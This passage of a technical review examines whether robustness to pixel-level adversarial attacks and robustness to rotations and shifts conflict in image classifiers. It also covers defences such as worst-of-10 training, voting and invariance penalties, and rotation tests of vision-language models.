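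On larger datasets, the evidence comes from comparing existing designs. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, gave shifted ImageNet pictures the same label 78% of the time, compared with more than 85% for newer convolutional networks, and it was more robust to PGD. Two vision transformers, at 78% and 84%, were also more robust than two ResNets, at 87% and 88%. These designs also differ in size, accuracy and how they process a picture, so shift invariance may not be the cause. The attack was fairly weak, with ten PGD steps from a single random start, and it might have worked better on some designs than on others.

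Singla and colleagues also found a case where the shift-invariant network was more robust. They made two artificial datasets with 2,000 values per input. In the first, each class was a set of random vectors at right angles to each other. In the second, one class contained waves with odd frequencies and the other contained waves with even frequencies. The table gives the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each network.

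| Data and network | 50 vectors per class | 100 vectors per class | 200 vectors per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Any shift of a wave is a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. Both are already in the dataset, so the shifted copies add no new directions in which a class varies. But the shifted copies of even one random vector can span all 2,000 dimensions, which leaves little distance between the classes.

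A further test suggests that the distance between classes affects pixel robustness more than the number of directions in which the data vary. Singla and colleagues gave all vectors in a class a common component, which pushes the classes apart, and trained fully connected networks on them. With the largest common component, the change needed to alter a network's prediction was 0.181 for 50 vectors per class and 0.170 for 200, although the larger set varies in four times as many directions. If so, shift invariance would reduce pixel robustness on data whose shifted classes lie close together, and could increase it on other data.

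### Training on rotated pictures

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, report opposition whichever kind of robustness the developer trains for. Their theorem uses a task similar to Tramèr and Boneh's, but the transformation leaves the strong feature in place and rearranges the weak ones, which carry a pattern of plus and minus signs. The strong feature is right with probability p. If a classifier's accuracy on randomly transformed inputs is s, its accuracy under pixel attack is at most

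1 − s(1 − p)/p

With p = 0.6 and s = 0.97, the limit is 35%.

The theorem seems to be about accuracy more than invariance. It limits how accurate a classifier can be under both attacks, whereas the main experiments measure how often an attack changes the network's label. A classifier that reads only the strong feature gives the same answer under every transformation and every small pixel attack, yet its accuracy stays at 60% because the feature is right only 60% of the time. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* defends measuring label changes instead of accuracy as reasonable when ordinary accuracy is high, but this classifier's ordinary accuracy is not high.

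Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images rotated at random by up to 30 degrees, then 60, and so on up to 180. As the range grew, the networks' labels became more stable under random rotation but less stable under PGD attacks. After training with the full range on CIFAR-10, PGD with a pixel budget of only 2/255 lowered the share of unchanged labels by more than half. The pattern also appeared with shifts and with rotation-equivariant networks. Conversely, adversarial training with larger pixel budgets made labels less stable under random rotations and shifts on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

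The accuracy figures are for a 16-layer CIFAR-10 network, tested against a pixel attack with a budget of 8/255 and against random rotations of up to 180 degrees.

| Training | Pixel attack | Original pictures | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 92.9 | 34.0 |
| Rotated pictures | 0.0 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| PGD | 44.9 | 80.1 | 33.1 |
| Rotated pictures, then PGD | 45.8 | 81.0 | 33.2 |
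| PGD, then rotated pictures | 0.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| PGD on rotated pictures | 32.8 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| Curriculum | 36.0 | 65.0 | 61.4 |
| Rotated pictures, then curriculum | 37.2 | 66.6 | 63.0 |

PGD training lowered accuracy on rotated pictures by only 0.9 percentage points, although it lowered accuracy on the originals by 12.8. Rotation training had almost no pixel robustness to reduce at this budget, because the ordinary network's accuracy under pixel attack was already only 0.1%. The two kinds of training therefore look close to independent here when used separately. But a network trained for both in two stages loses what it learned in the first, and one trained with PGD on rotated pictures does much worse than the specialised networks on each measure.

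Part of that drop in accuracy comes from the training method. In the curriculum, Kamath and colleagues start with rotations of up to 120 degrees and pixel changes of up to 2/255, and increase both whenever the training schedule lowers the learning rate. Starting the curriculum from a network already trained on rotated pictures raised all three accuracies by 4 to 12 points over plain PGD on rotated pictures. Because a better schedule closed this part of the gap, a fundamental limit cannot explain it. The remaining gaps, about 8 points under pixel attack and 21 under rotation, may be due to a real conflict, the network's size, or further faults in the training.

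The PGD results here depend little on the number of attack steps. According to the supplement, going from 10 steps to 100 lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 45.1% to 43.3%, and that of a network trained with PGD on rotated images from 33.1% to 32.7%.

### Rotation-equivariant networks under pixel attack

The main evidence that the two kinds of robustness help each other comes from networks with rotation built in. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested three such designs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found them significantly more robust to small rotations and shifts than ordinary networks. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, October 2025) reported that such designs also resist pixel attacks, without adversarial training.

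The rotation-equivariant layers apply each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. If the image rotates by 90 degrees, the feature maps rotate with it and swap places in a predictable way. The scale-equivariant layers apply the same filters to several resized copies of the image. In most of the networks, only the first stage is equivariant. It passes the input through an ordinary branch, a rotation branch and a scale branch in parallel, and the rest of the network processes their combined output.

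On CIFAR-100, PGD with a budget of 0.01 left an ordinary network with 2.5% accuracy. Adding the scale branch raised this to 21.3%, the rotation branch to 24.7%, and both together to 29.6%. At a budget of 0.04, the accuracy of the network with both branches fell to 6.0%.

A ten-layer network with rotation-equivariant filters in every layer did much better. The table compares its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD with that of a conventional, adversarially trained network.

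| Pixel budget | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary design, adversarial training | 67.0 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 42.1 |
| Rotation-equivariant, no adversarial training | 65.0 | 58.9 | 52.4 | 37.8 |

This result is remarkable because, at nearly the same budget as in the third column, PGD left Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 0.8% accuracy. Before crediting the equivariant design with the difference, one has to rule out that the network only appears robust because its gradients are masked, as happened with the adversarially trained MNIST network under ℓ2 attacks.

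The published tests do not rule out gradient masking. Wang, Uddin and colleagues used PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method, but did not state the number of PGD steps or restarts. They also did not report an attack that works without gradients, or one adapted to the equivariant design. PGD found more errors than the one-step attack at every budget, and at 0.10 it left 12.5% accuracy, compared with 44.9%, so the gradients carry some useful information. But a network can partly mask its gradients, and a longer or better-aimed attack would then find many more errors.

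Their theory also does not settle whether the two kinds of resistance help or hinder each other. They proved that, in an equivariant network, the input gradient has the same length at a picture and at its rotated copies. Such a network is equally robust at every orientation, but that robustness may be low. Kamath and colleagues similarly point out that a pixel attack fools a perfectly invariant network just as often on transformed pictures as on the originals.

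Results on corrupted pictures also complicate the account. Wang, Uddin and colleagues attacked their networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur, fog and similar defects. With an attack budget of 0.01, average accuracy was 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% for the one with a rotation branch, but only 3.0% for the one with both rotation and scale branches, which had been the most robust on clean pictures. If equivariance itself made networks robust to pixel changes, adding more of it should not make a network less robust than the ordinary one.

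### Training against both attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist both attacks. For each training picture, they made a pixel-attacked copy and a transformed copy, then trained either on both copies or on whichever had the higher loss. The resulting networks resisted both attacks, but they usually made errors on a further 5% to 10% of pictures compared with networks trained against a single attack. The two kinds of robustness therefore conflicted on these real pictures, but much less than in the theorem, where the conflict is nearly total.

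*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* adds a third attack, which displaces each pixel separately. Its training method combines four losses, one for the original pictures and one for each attack, and recalculates their weights during training so that no single loss dominates. The table gives average accuracy over several attack strengths, so the numbers are not comparable with those of other studies.

| Training | MNIST: pixel | MNIST: rotation and shift | CIFAR-10: pixel | CIFAR-10: rotation and shift |
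|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.4 | 16.7 | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| Pixel attacks | 98.4 | 12.8 | 70.2 | 18.9 |
| Both kinds of transformation | 0.2 | 78.8 | 12.1 | 41.0 |
| All three attacks, equal weights | 92.7 | 88.8 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| All three attacks, adjusted weights | 88.1 | 90.4 | 51.7 | 66.4 |

Pixel training alone appears to reduce robustness to rotation and shift, severely on CIFAR-10. Joint training still makes the network more robust than an ordinary one to both pixel changes and transformations, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the jointly trained network also resists rotations and shifts better than the network trained only on transformations. Adjusting the weights matters more when the pixel attacks used in training are stronger. With a budget of 16/255, equal weights reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy on original pictures from 91.4% to 56.4%, while one setting of the adjusted weights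 kept it at 79.7% and gave a higher score for rotation and shift.

The rotation and shift scores may be unreliable because they come from a gradient attack, which can miss errors. On CIFAR-10, the drop from 57.3 to 18.9 resembles one that Engstrom and colleagues measured with their own gradient attack, but their drop disappeared under grid search. The apparent conflict between the two kinds of resistance may therefore largely reflect how well the gradient attack works on each network. The attack may also have missed errors after joint training, so the high scores there are uncertain too.

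*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* found a different relation for attacks that displace each pixel separately. Strengthening the training against pixel changes, by using more PGD steps, increased resistance to displacement on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs. This is consistent with the displacement attack's resemblance to a pixel attack. The relation to pixel robustness therefore depends on the transformation, and results for displacement are weak evidence about rotation.

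### Sources of the disagreement and a test to settle it

Some of the results may disagree because the networks had to treat different numbers of transformed copies alike. A 28-by-28 picture has 784 wrap-around shifts but only four quarter turns. In the dot example, a linear classifier that has to ignore quarter turns needs equal weights only at the four positions the dot can reach, so the margin falls from 2 to 2/√4 = 1. For shifts, it falls to 0.071. Building in quarter turns should therefore reduce pixel robustness far less than building in shifts. This could explain why Wang, Uddin and colleagues saw no harm from their design, but not why they saw such a large gain.

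How a network acquires its invariance may also matter. Wang, Uddin and colleagues changed the network's design, while Kamath and colleagues kept the design fixed and widened the range of rotations in training. The wider range reduced pixel robustness, even in networks with quarter-turn symmetry built in. Yang and colleagues found that training with a penalty on outputs that change under transformation gave better spatial robustness than handcrafted equivariant networks, which have symmetries built in.

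The easiest useful experiment would be to attack the ten-layer equivariant network again, using both PGD with hundreds of steps and many restarts and an attack that needs only the network's decisions. For comparison, one would train a version with ordinary filters and the same number of weights. If the equivariant network's accuracy at a budget of 0.03 fell from 52% to nearly zero, the main evidence that the two kinds of resistance help each other would be gone.

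Deciding between all three answers would take a larger experiment on one dataset, with networks of the same size and similar accuracy on the original pictures. Some networks would have no added invariance, some would have invariance to shifts, quarter turns or finer rotations built in, and others would learn the same invariances from transformed training pictures. For shifts, a network that chooses its sampling positions based on the signal would be especially useful, because a researcher can switch that rule on or off without changing the number of weights. Each network would need a version with adversarial training and one without, because without it, robustness may already be too close to zero to show a drop.

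The researcher would then measure pixel robustness with the strong attacks described above, and spatial robustness with a fine grid search. If the two are independent, pixel robustness should stay level as spatial robustness rises. If they conflict in the way Singla and colleagues describe, pixel robustness should fall most where the network has to treat the most transformed copies alike and the classes end up closest together. If invariance helps, pixel robustness should rise even under the attack that uses no gradients.

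## Whether training and larger models remove the weakness to transformations

Adversarial training needs a new harmful version of each training picture every time the picture comes up, because the weights have changed since the last time. For pixel changes, a few steps of PGD are enough to find one. For rotations and shifts, gradient search misses most errors and grid search takes too long. With the 775-combination grid, each training step would need 775 forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, making training 388 times slower if both kinds of pass take equally long. A rough landscape is therefore a bigger problem for a developer, who has to repeat the search millions of times, than for an attacker, who may need it only once.

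### Worst-of-10 training and voting

Engstrom and colleagues approximated the worst case by transforming each training picture in ten random ways, running the network on all ten, and training only on the one with the highest loss. The ten forward passes and one backward pass make training about six times slower. For comparison, they also trained networks on a single random transformation of each picture, which adds very little computation.

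Voting, their other defence, needs no retraining. Like smoothing, it classifies randomly transformed copies of a picture and returns the most common label. It rotates the copies by up to 15 degrees and shifts them by up to 5% of the picture's size, which is half the attacker's range.

Accuracy under grid search, in per cent:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
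| Ordinary, with voting | 18.8 | 7.9 | 40.2 |
| One random transformation | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| One random transformation, with voting | 95.3 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10, with voting | 97.0 | 77.3 | 56.5 |

On MNIST, training on one random transformation per picture is nearly enough to remove the weakness. On ImageNet, it adds only 1.5 points to accuracy under attack, while training on the worst of 10 random transformations adds 21. When worst-of-10 training was combined with voting, training on rotations of up to 40 degrees, more than the attacker may use, raised accuracy under attack to 98% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it stayed at 56%, about three quarters of the network's accuracy on the original pictures.

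Part of the gap between the two kinds of training on ImageNet may have another cause. Training on single random transformations lowered accuracy on the original pictures from 76.0% to 66.0%, but worst-of-10 training left it at 76.1%, which is odd because the worst of ten transformations should be harder to learn from than a single random one. The random crops used in ordinary ImageNet training also give some protection. When Engstrom and colleagues left them out, accuracy under grid search fell from 31.4% to 16.5%.

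Testing these networks only with a gradient attack would have missed their remaining weakness to transformations. For the ImageNet network trained on single random transformations, accuracy was 66.1% under the gradient attack, no lower than on the original images, but 32.9% under grid search.

Some of the protection from training also depends on how the software fills the corners that rotation leaves empty. A CIFAR-10 network trained on transformed pictures with black corners kept 59.9% accuracy under grid search with black corners, but only 40.6% when the corners were filled with a mirror image of the picture. Alternating between the two fillings in training gave 57.0% accuracy with black corners and 52.6% with mirrored ones. The first network had evidently learned to cope with rotated pictures that had black corners, which fits Azulay and Weiss's claim that training teaches invariance only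 for pictures like those in the training set.

### When voting helps

Voting works well on a jagged loss landscape, where the wrong angles are narrow and isolated, because most of the copies land on angles that the network handles correctly. It works less well on a landscape with broad regions of error. Suppose the network labels 80% of the nearby transformations correctly and gives the rest the same wrong label. A majority vote of nine random copies is then right 98% of the time. If the network labels only 40% correctly, the vote is right 27% of the time, which is worse than using a single random copy.

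Voting probably lowered the accuracy of the ordinary MNIST network because that network had never trained on rotated digits. If the attacker has already turned a digit by 30 degrees, the copies used for voting cover angles from 15 to 45 degrees. Voting also lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on original pictures, from 92.6% to 80.4%. After worst-of-10 training, voting raised accuracy on the originals slightly, to 93.4%.

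Grid search is a harsh test for a random defence. If the program draws new copies for each of the 775 pictures and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a wrong vote on each, the attacker has a 54% chance of finding at least one error. An attacker who can submit only one picture would succeed much less often.

### Penalising outputs that change

Worst-of-10 training rewards a network for giving the transformed picture the right label. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for giving the original and the transformed picture different outputs. Training then minimises

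L(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x))

Here x is the original picture, x′ the transformed one, y the correct label and f(x) the network's output. D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One choice of D that worked well was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = sum over all labels of p′ · ln(p′ / p)

where p′ is the probability that the network gives a label for the transformed picture and p the probability for the original. If a network with two labels gives the correct one 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the rotated copy, D is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The network labels both pictures correctly, yet it still pays a penalty. If the penalty reached zero for every transformation, the loss would be the same at every angle and shift, and the landscape would have no peaks at all.

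The table gives results for a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Gradient search here means taking five steps from a random starting point for each training picture. For the last row, the training data also includes the original pictures.

| Training | Original pictures | Grid search |
|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| One random transformation, with penalty | 89.5 | 73.2 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8 | 71.2 |
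| Worst-of-10, with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 |
| Gradient search | 91.8 | 69.7 |
| Gradient search, with penalty | 90.0 | 78.9 |

Training with the penalty and a single random transformation per picture worked slightly better than worst-of-10 training without the penalty, and took a fraction of the computation. Trying 20 transformations instead of 10 hardly helped further.

The results for gradient search are unexpected, because Engstrom and colleagues had ruled it out for training. It remained a poor attack, leaving the unpenalised network in the fifth row with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for grid search. But it produced useful training pictures, and with the penalty it gave the best network. Training probably doesn't need the worst transformation at each step. The network saw each picture about 100 times, and the search started from a new point each time, so moderately harmful transformations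 could together cover the range well.

The gains remain when the test grid is finer. Yang and colleagues trained networks on original pictures together with the worst of ten transformations, with and without a penalty. On their finer grid of 7,500 combinations, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 65.7% without the penalty and from 75.9% to 74.6% with it, so the penalised network's advantage grew from 7.8 to 8.9 percentage points.

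They also plotted which angles caused errors for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. For networks trained in this mixed way, these angles were less scattered with a penalty than without. This suggests a smoother landscape, although the plots show only right and wrong answers, not the loss. Training on transformed pictures alone, without a penalty, also had this effect.

Yang and colleagues proved that robustness to transformations need not reduce accuracy on the original pictures. If all transformed copies of a picture share the same true label, and no picture is a copy of two different originals, then some invariant classifier has both the lowest worst-case loss and the lowest ordinary loss. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent that classifier. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy on the original pictures rose from 95.5% with ordinary training to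 96.1% with worst-of-10 and the penalty, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 92.1% to 90.4%.

The remaining weakness grows with the difficulty of the task. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 labels instead of ten. The best CIFAR-100 network's accuracy fell from 68.4% on original pictures to 52.6% under grid search, so it kept 77% of its accuracy, while the best CIFAR-10 network kept 88%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, Engstrom and colleagues' best network kept a share similar to the CIFAR-100 network's. Large pictures are therefore not needed to explain why training falls short on ImageNet.

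### Size and robustness in 18 ImageNet networks

None of these experiments varied the size of the network much. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used their search program, GeoRobust, to compare 18 trained ImageNet networks from a public collection. GeoRobust could rotate, shift and scale each picture within the same limits as in their comparison with grid search. They concluded that networks with more weights tend to be more robust, and that adding layers helps more than widening them.

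The table shows 13 of the 18 networks, ordered by accuracy under attack. ViT, BEiT, Swin and XCiT are vision transformers, and gMLP is a simpler design that also works on image patches.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Original pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT, large | 230 | 85.6 | 65.6 |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNet101 | 45 | 80.0 | 54.2 |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 78.4 | 54.0 |
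| ResNet152 | 60 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 69 | 81.6 | 49.4 |
| ViT, large, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4 | 49.2 |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| gMLP | 19 | 78.0 | 40.8 |
| XCiT | 84 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6 | 23.4 |
| ResNet34 | 22 | 64.4 | 10.6 |

The claim about size holds within two families. The large ViT beat the smaller one with the same patch size by 8 points, and the large BEiT beat the smaller BEiT by 9. Across all 18 networks, however, the rank correlation between the number of weights and accuracy under attack is only about 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The smallest network, gMLP, did better than Swin and about as well as XCiT, though each of those has more than four times as many weights.

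Accuracy on the original pictures predicts accuracy under attack much better, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a network that mislabels the original picture has already failed. But more accurate networks also kept a larger share of their accuracy under attack, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

The evidence on depth is thin. Accuracy under attack was 54.0% for ResNet50, 54.2% for ResNet101 and 53.8% for ResNet152, so the added layers made no visible difference. Wang and colleagues' conclusion therefore rests mainly on the wide network doing worse. Most of the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of about 500 pictures, and chance alone can shift a result by several points in a set that small. In the comparison with grid search, GeoRobust left a ResNet50 with 46% accuracy under the same transformations, 8 points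 below the 54.0% reported here, and that difference is as large as the gain from the bigger ViT.

Two other comparisons suggest that something besides size explains the differences. The two smaller ViTs have nearly the same number of weights, but the one that cuts pictures into 32-pixel patches did 18 points worse than the one with 16-pixel patches. This fits Gruver and colleagues' finding that the patch step contributes most to a transformer's sensitivity. ResNet34 and ResNet50 are also close in size, but their scores under attack differ by 43 points. ResNet34's low accuracy on original pictures suggests that its training was much weaker.

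Wang and colleagues' ranking does not list what each network was trained on. Public collections often include both networks trained only on ImageNet and networks first trained on far more images, and training procedures also differ in how strongly they crop and distort images. Either difference could produce the pattern in the table. BEiT first learns to fill in hidden parts of images, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this teaches it about geometry. Testing that, or the effect of size, would require training networks of several sizes on the same images with the same procedure.

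### Rotated pictures in 2026

Standard networks still lose accuracy on rotated pictures, and the newest attempt to fix this helped only slightly. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a 50-layer ResNet and ConvNeXt-B, a more modern convolutional network, on ImageNet pictures rotated by 15, 30 and 45 degrees in either direction. They also cropped the pictures off-centre, which imitates a shift, stretched their corners, and shrank them to 50–80% of their size.

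Their repair first finds the parts of a picture that support the network's label. It divides the picture into 16 regions and adds them one at a time, always choosing the region that best supports the label, until the network gives the label a probability of 0.7. It then transforms the picture and penalises the network if the matching regions no longer rank highest at each step. This trains the network to rely on the same part of the object after a transformation, whereas Yang and colleagues' penalty trains it to give the same output.

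| | Original | Rotated | Cropped | Stretched | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.3 | 67.7 | 72.6 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| ResNet50, repaired | 80.2 | 68.3 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 78.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B, repaired | 83.5 | 75.2 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 79.7 |

Before the repair, the ResNet lost 12.7 points under rotation and ConvNeXt-B lost 8.4, so the more modern network does better but is still quite vulnerable. The repair recovered 0.7 points for the ResNet and none for ConvNeXt-B.

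These figures are averages over fixed angles, and accuracy at the worst angle for each picture would be lower. Engstrom and colleagues found that an ordinary ImageNet network was 67.9% accurate under a random rotation of up to 30 degrees and 45.0% accurate under the worst one. The remaining weakness also extends beyond rotation and convolutional networks, since Shifman and Weiss found in 2024 that single-pixel shifts still changed some of DINOv2's labels.

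Jiao and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual poses and places. The model scored 81.4% on ImageNet but 36.1% on ObjectNet. Pose explains only part of this gap, because the backgrounds are also unfamiliar. The repair raised the ObjectNet score to 40.9%.

### Naming a rotation and recognising a rotated object

Many recent tests of rotation concern vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Most of these tests require the model to name or predict a rotation, and failing at that is different from mislabelling a rotated object. A perfectly invariant classifier gives the same output at every angle, so it could label every rotated dog correctly even though its output contains no information about the angle.

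Trying to undo an attacker's transformation can also lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained one network to estimate how an attacker had rotated and shifted a CIFAR-10 picture, used the estimate to reverse both changes, and passed the result to a classifier. Accuracy under grid search was 43% to 45%, compared with 58% for the same classifier without correction. The estimates were good. When Yang and colleagues subtracted them from the attacker's transformation and applied only the remainder to the original picture, accuracy rose to 83% or 84%. A real defender doesn't have the original picture and has to transform the attacked one a second time, which blends its pixels again and leaves more of the frame empty.

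In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asked leading models to choose the correct angle from those four options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 50 photographs, where guessing would give 25%.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
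| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |

The models usually identified upright and upside-down pictures correctly but confused the two sideways positions. In a larger test with only those two options, GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of 300 pictures turned counter-clockwise and for 259 of 300 turned clockwise, so its answers barely depended on the direction.

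Training did not remove this confusion. Niu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but whenever its accuracy at either 90 or 270 degrees improved, its accuracy at the other fell. A form of voting worked better. Niu and colleagues turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked about all four versions, subtracted the added angle from each answer and took the most common result. Two of the four versions are always upright or upside down, and the answers for those positions are reliable. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees from 21% to 86%. The method takes four queries per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

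Newer models show a similar gap between detecting a rotation and measuring it. *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) tested 12 models on objects shown before and after a rotation. The strongest model detected nearly every rotation, but even rough estimates of the angle were close to guessing. When asked for an exact angle, the models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time. A linear classifier applied to the models' internal values estimated the rotation better than the models' own answers did, so the models had some of the information but failed to use it.

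Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, asked nine open models what a short string would look like upside down (68 becomes 89, for example). Most of the models could read both the original and the upside-down string almost perfectly, but none predicted the upside-down string correctly more than 6.1% of the time. The upside-down strings are ordinary legible text, so reading them does not test whether a model can recognise rotated objects. Prediction was still hard when the models received the original as typed text, so the failure is not purely visual.

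Another part of the same study tested something closer to object recognition, using 68 pictures that show one thing upright and another upside down, such as optical illusions and icons. Each of the nine models recognised the upside-down version 12 to 19 points less often than the upright one. But the two versions have different correct answers, and the upside-down one may be harder to make out, even for a person.

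To test a vision-language model for the weakness that Engstrom and colleagues found, one would rotate and shift ordinary photographs by small random amounts and ask the model to name the object in each version. Worst-of-10 requires ten queries per photograph, so a test on 1,000 photographs would take 10,000 queries.
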